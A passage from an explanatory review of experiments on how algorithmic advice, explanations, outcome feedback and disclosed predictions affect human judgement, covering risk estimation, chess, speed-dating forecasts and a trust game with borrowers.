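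People made better final estimates with selective advice than with constant advice, even though selective advice appeared for only 37% of the defendants. The last column helps show whether people learned, because it covers their first estimates, which they made before seeing any advice on the case. These estimates improved relative to the algorithm's in every group with advice, but they improved significantly over the session only in the two groups with selective advice.

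Noti and Chen add that first estimates improved only weakly when compared with what the defendants went on to do. People could still have scored better on the measure in the last column partly by learning to give lower numbers. Someone who put every defendant's risk at 0% would match or beat the algorithm on everyone who kept to the terms, about two-thirds of the defendants, without being able to tell one defendant from another. The final estimates in the group with the program did tend to be low. With 30% as the dividing line, this group wrongly classed 23% of the people who kept to the terms as high-risk, compared with 53% in the group without advice, but it missed 51% of those who broke them, compared with 36%.

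Participants never learned the outcomes, so they could learn only from the algorithm's estimates. Those who saw an estimate every time came to imitate the algorithm. It never put anyone's risk at zero, and they almost stopped choosing zero themselves. People without advice chose zero for 10.5% of defendants and were more accurate on those defendants than on average, so the people with constant advice gave up predictions they could have made well. People with selective advice still chose zero 11% of the time.

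The algorithm stayed available to the end, so this was not a full before-and-after test. People may take less care over a first estimate if they expect a chance to revise it. A final block of defendants without the algorithm would have shown whether the improvement lasted.

### After the AI names the best move

Advice can also affect the decisions that come directly after it. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues studied this in chess, where computers are far better than people and the quality of each move is easy to measure. Their 2025 working paper *Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration* covers the experiment. According to their account for the Wharton School, about 300 players from 55 countries took part, including 36 with official master titles.

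In some games, players received the best move from the AI at certain critical moments. In others, they received only an alert that the position was important. In the rest, they received no help.

Players who were told the best move did better on that turn than players who only received an alert, but they made more mistakes and took longer to decide on the following turns, when they had no advice. Players who received an alert thought harder about the critical move and played better afterwards. Both kinds of help led to better results than no help. For expert players, alerts provided more than 70% of the benefit of naming the move. Less experienced players gained less from alerts.

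Poulidis and colleagues think that being given a move interrupts players' thinking, so they put in less effort and are unprepared for what comes next. The move may also lead to a position that is too hard for them to play well. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues point out in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* that the best move is best only if the player follows it with other excellent moves, which people may fail to find. A computer might sacrifice a knight for an attack that wins in eight precise moves. A player who copies the sacrifice but misses the third move is worse off than if she had played something simpler.

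The two explanations lead to different remedies. If naming the move makes players stop thinking, the AI should name moves less often. If it puts them in positions they can't handle, the AI should recommend moves that suit the player, and perhaps explain the plan behind them. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could take the positions that arise after the recommended moves and give them to other players of the same strength who hadn't received any advice. If those players make just as many mistakes, the positions are the problem.

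Either way, good advice led to worse later decisions. But the later moves belonged to the same game, so the result doesn't show that players became weaker at chess. It applies most directly to work in which one decision leads to the next, such as treating a patient over several days. It applies less directly to separate decisions, such as a loan officer's decisions on different applications.

### Explanations compared with outcome feedback

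Telling people how their decisions turned out is an older way to improve judgement than explaining a model. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, compared the two methods in a pair of experiments with 1,511 people. Participants estimated how likely each of 12 couples from a speed-dating event was to want a second date. They then saw an AI's estimate for each couple and could revise their own.

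Ahn and colleagues randomly split participants into three equal groups. One saw no explanation, one saw a chart of which information mattered most to the model overall, and one saw the same kind of chart for the particular couple. A random half of each group also learned, after each revised estimate, whether the couple had matched.

The main measure is the weight of advice, which reflects reliance, although the researchers call it "behavioural trust". The table gives approximate effects in standard deviations, taken from the midpoints of the published intervals. Asterisks mark statistically significant effects.

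| Measure | What people received | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | Outcome feedback | +0.30* | +0.27* |
| Weight of advice | Overall explanation | +0.15* | +0.09 |
| Weight of advice | Explanation for the couple | +0.13 | +0.14 |
| Error | Outcome feedback | −0.16* | −0.05 |
| Error | Overall explanation | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Error | Explanation for the couple | −0.05 | +0.01 |

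Feedback made people rely on the AI more, while explanations had smaller effects that depended on the details of the analysis. Neither improved accuracy much. This seems odd at first because the AI was better at the task than most people, so relying on it more should have helped.

One reason is that feedback pushed people to extremes. People with feedback moved past the AI's estimate in 21% of their revisions, compared with 8% for people without it. For instance, someone might move from 40% to 90% when the AI had estimated 70%. Revisions away from the AI's estimate were also more common with feedback, at about 7% compared with about 3%. People often moved away from the AI's estimate after following the AI on an earlier couple and finding that their own first estimate had been closer.

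Even the small gain in accuracy may overstate how much the feedback helped. Ahn and colleagues' main measure was the absolute difference between the estimate and the outcome, which was not the measure they had planned to use. Suppose the AI gives couples a 70% chance of matching, and seven in ten of them do match. Someone who copies the AI's estimate is off by 0.42 on average, while someone who answers 100% is off by only 0.30. By squared error, which determined participants' pay, copying does better (0.21 against 0.30). The main measure can therefore reward overconfidence, although the researchers also ran checks with squared errors.

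Berger and colleagues' reanalysis of past studies suggested that explanations might help once people also learn the outcomes. Ahn and colleagues varied explanations and outcome feedback independently and found no sign that they worked better together, though ten scored couples may have been too few for a benefit to appear. The experiments did not end with a round without the AI, so they show how feedback changes people's use of an AI but not whether it improves their own judgement.

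In the nutrition experiments, people learned little when they were told only whether they were right, and roughly twice as much when they were also told why. Gajos and Mamykina cite earlier work in which people told only whether they were right learned no more than people given no feedback. Someone who hears only "not quite" knows she has made a mistake, but she still has to guess which belief caused it.

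Outcomes are even less informative when luck plays a part. If 25% of renters and 20% of owners default, an officer would need to follow roughly 1,100 loans of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. She would wait years for the results and never learn whether the applicants she rejected would have repaid. She could learn far more from a summary of how she and the model have each performed over many past cases, which is in effect an audit result, than from her last ten decisions.

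### When people learn their own score

Borrowers and job applicants may also learn what a model has predicted about them. In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, Bauer and Gill (2023) tested whether learning the prediction changes the behaviour being predicted.

Their 566 participants played borrowers in a game with real money. An investor can keep 10 units or hand them over. If she hands them over, the borrower receives 30 and may return any amount, including nothing. Before the game, participants answered a questionnaire, and some then learned that a model had used their answers to predict whether they would return more than 10 units. The researchers varied whether borrowers believed the investor had seen this prediction, and whether it came from an algorithm or from human experts.

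Borrowers who heard nothing about a prediction returned 12.15 units on average. The others returned these amounts:

| Source of the prediction | Had the investor seen it? | Predicted to return more than 10 | Predicted to return 10 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Yes | 13.45 | 9.13 |
| Algorithm | No | 13.22 | 10.45 |
| Human experts | Yes | 13.77 | 12.03 |
| Human experts | No | 13.58 | 10.74 |

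People behaved more as the algorithm predicted, mainly when it had misjudged them. When the investor had seen the prediction, generous people labelled selfish returned 9.49 units, compared with 13.73 for generous people who saw no prediction. Selfish people labelled generous returned 12.46 units, compared with 9.41 for selfish people who saw no prediction. Correct predictions had no significant effect, perhaps because those borrowers already behaved much as predicted.

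The labels "generous" and "selfish" are approximate. Bauer and Gill divided people by their answer to a single survey question, which correctly classified only 63% of the borrowers who saw no prediction. Some of the predictions they counted as wrong were therefore probably right.

Bauer and Gill propose two reasons for the change. The prediction may anchor the borrower's idea of how much people normally return, which would happen even if the investor hadn't seen it. And a borrower who knows that the investor went ahead despite a bad prediction can tell himself that she doesn't expect much back, and use that as an excuse to keep more. Borrowers' guesses about what investors expected fit both explanations. They fell from 12.56 units without a prediction to 9.14 when only the borrower knew of the algorithm's bad prediction, and to 5.79 when the investor knew too.

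The excuse had less effect when the prediction came from human experts. Borrowers guessed that investors expected about 6.4 units, almost as little as with the algorithm, but they returned 12.03. They seem to have thought that investors took experts more seriously than algorithms, so investing against the experts' opinion showed real trust, which they ought to repay.

Participants decided what they would do under both predictions before learning which one applied to them. This let the researchers compare how the same person would respond to a right and a wrong score, but it also drew attention to the contrast and may have exaggerated the effect. Real borrowers face contracts, fees and damage to their credit records, so they have less freedom to act on a bad score. Bauer and Gill suggest that a borrower who got a loan despite a low score might pay late rather than default.

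The change in behaviour also made the algorithm look more accurate. When borrowers knew their predictions and knew the investor had seen them, the same model's accuracy was 19.4% higher than among borrowers who knew neither. An auditor who compared disclosed scores with later repayments could therefore overrate the model. To avoid this, she would need repayment records from borrowers who had not seen their scores.

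Bauer and Gill told borrowers how the model worked in general but did not explain individual predictions, so we can't tell from their experiment how such explanations would affect borrowers. A borrower who could see that his low score came from a wrong entry in his file might dismiss the score or ask the lender to correct the error, instead of behaving as the score predicted. But a plausible explanation might also make a wrong score harder to dismiss.
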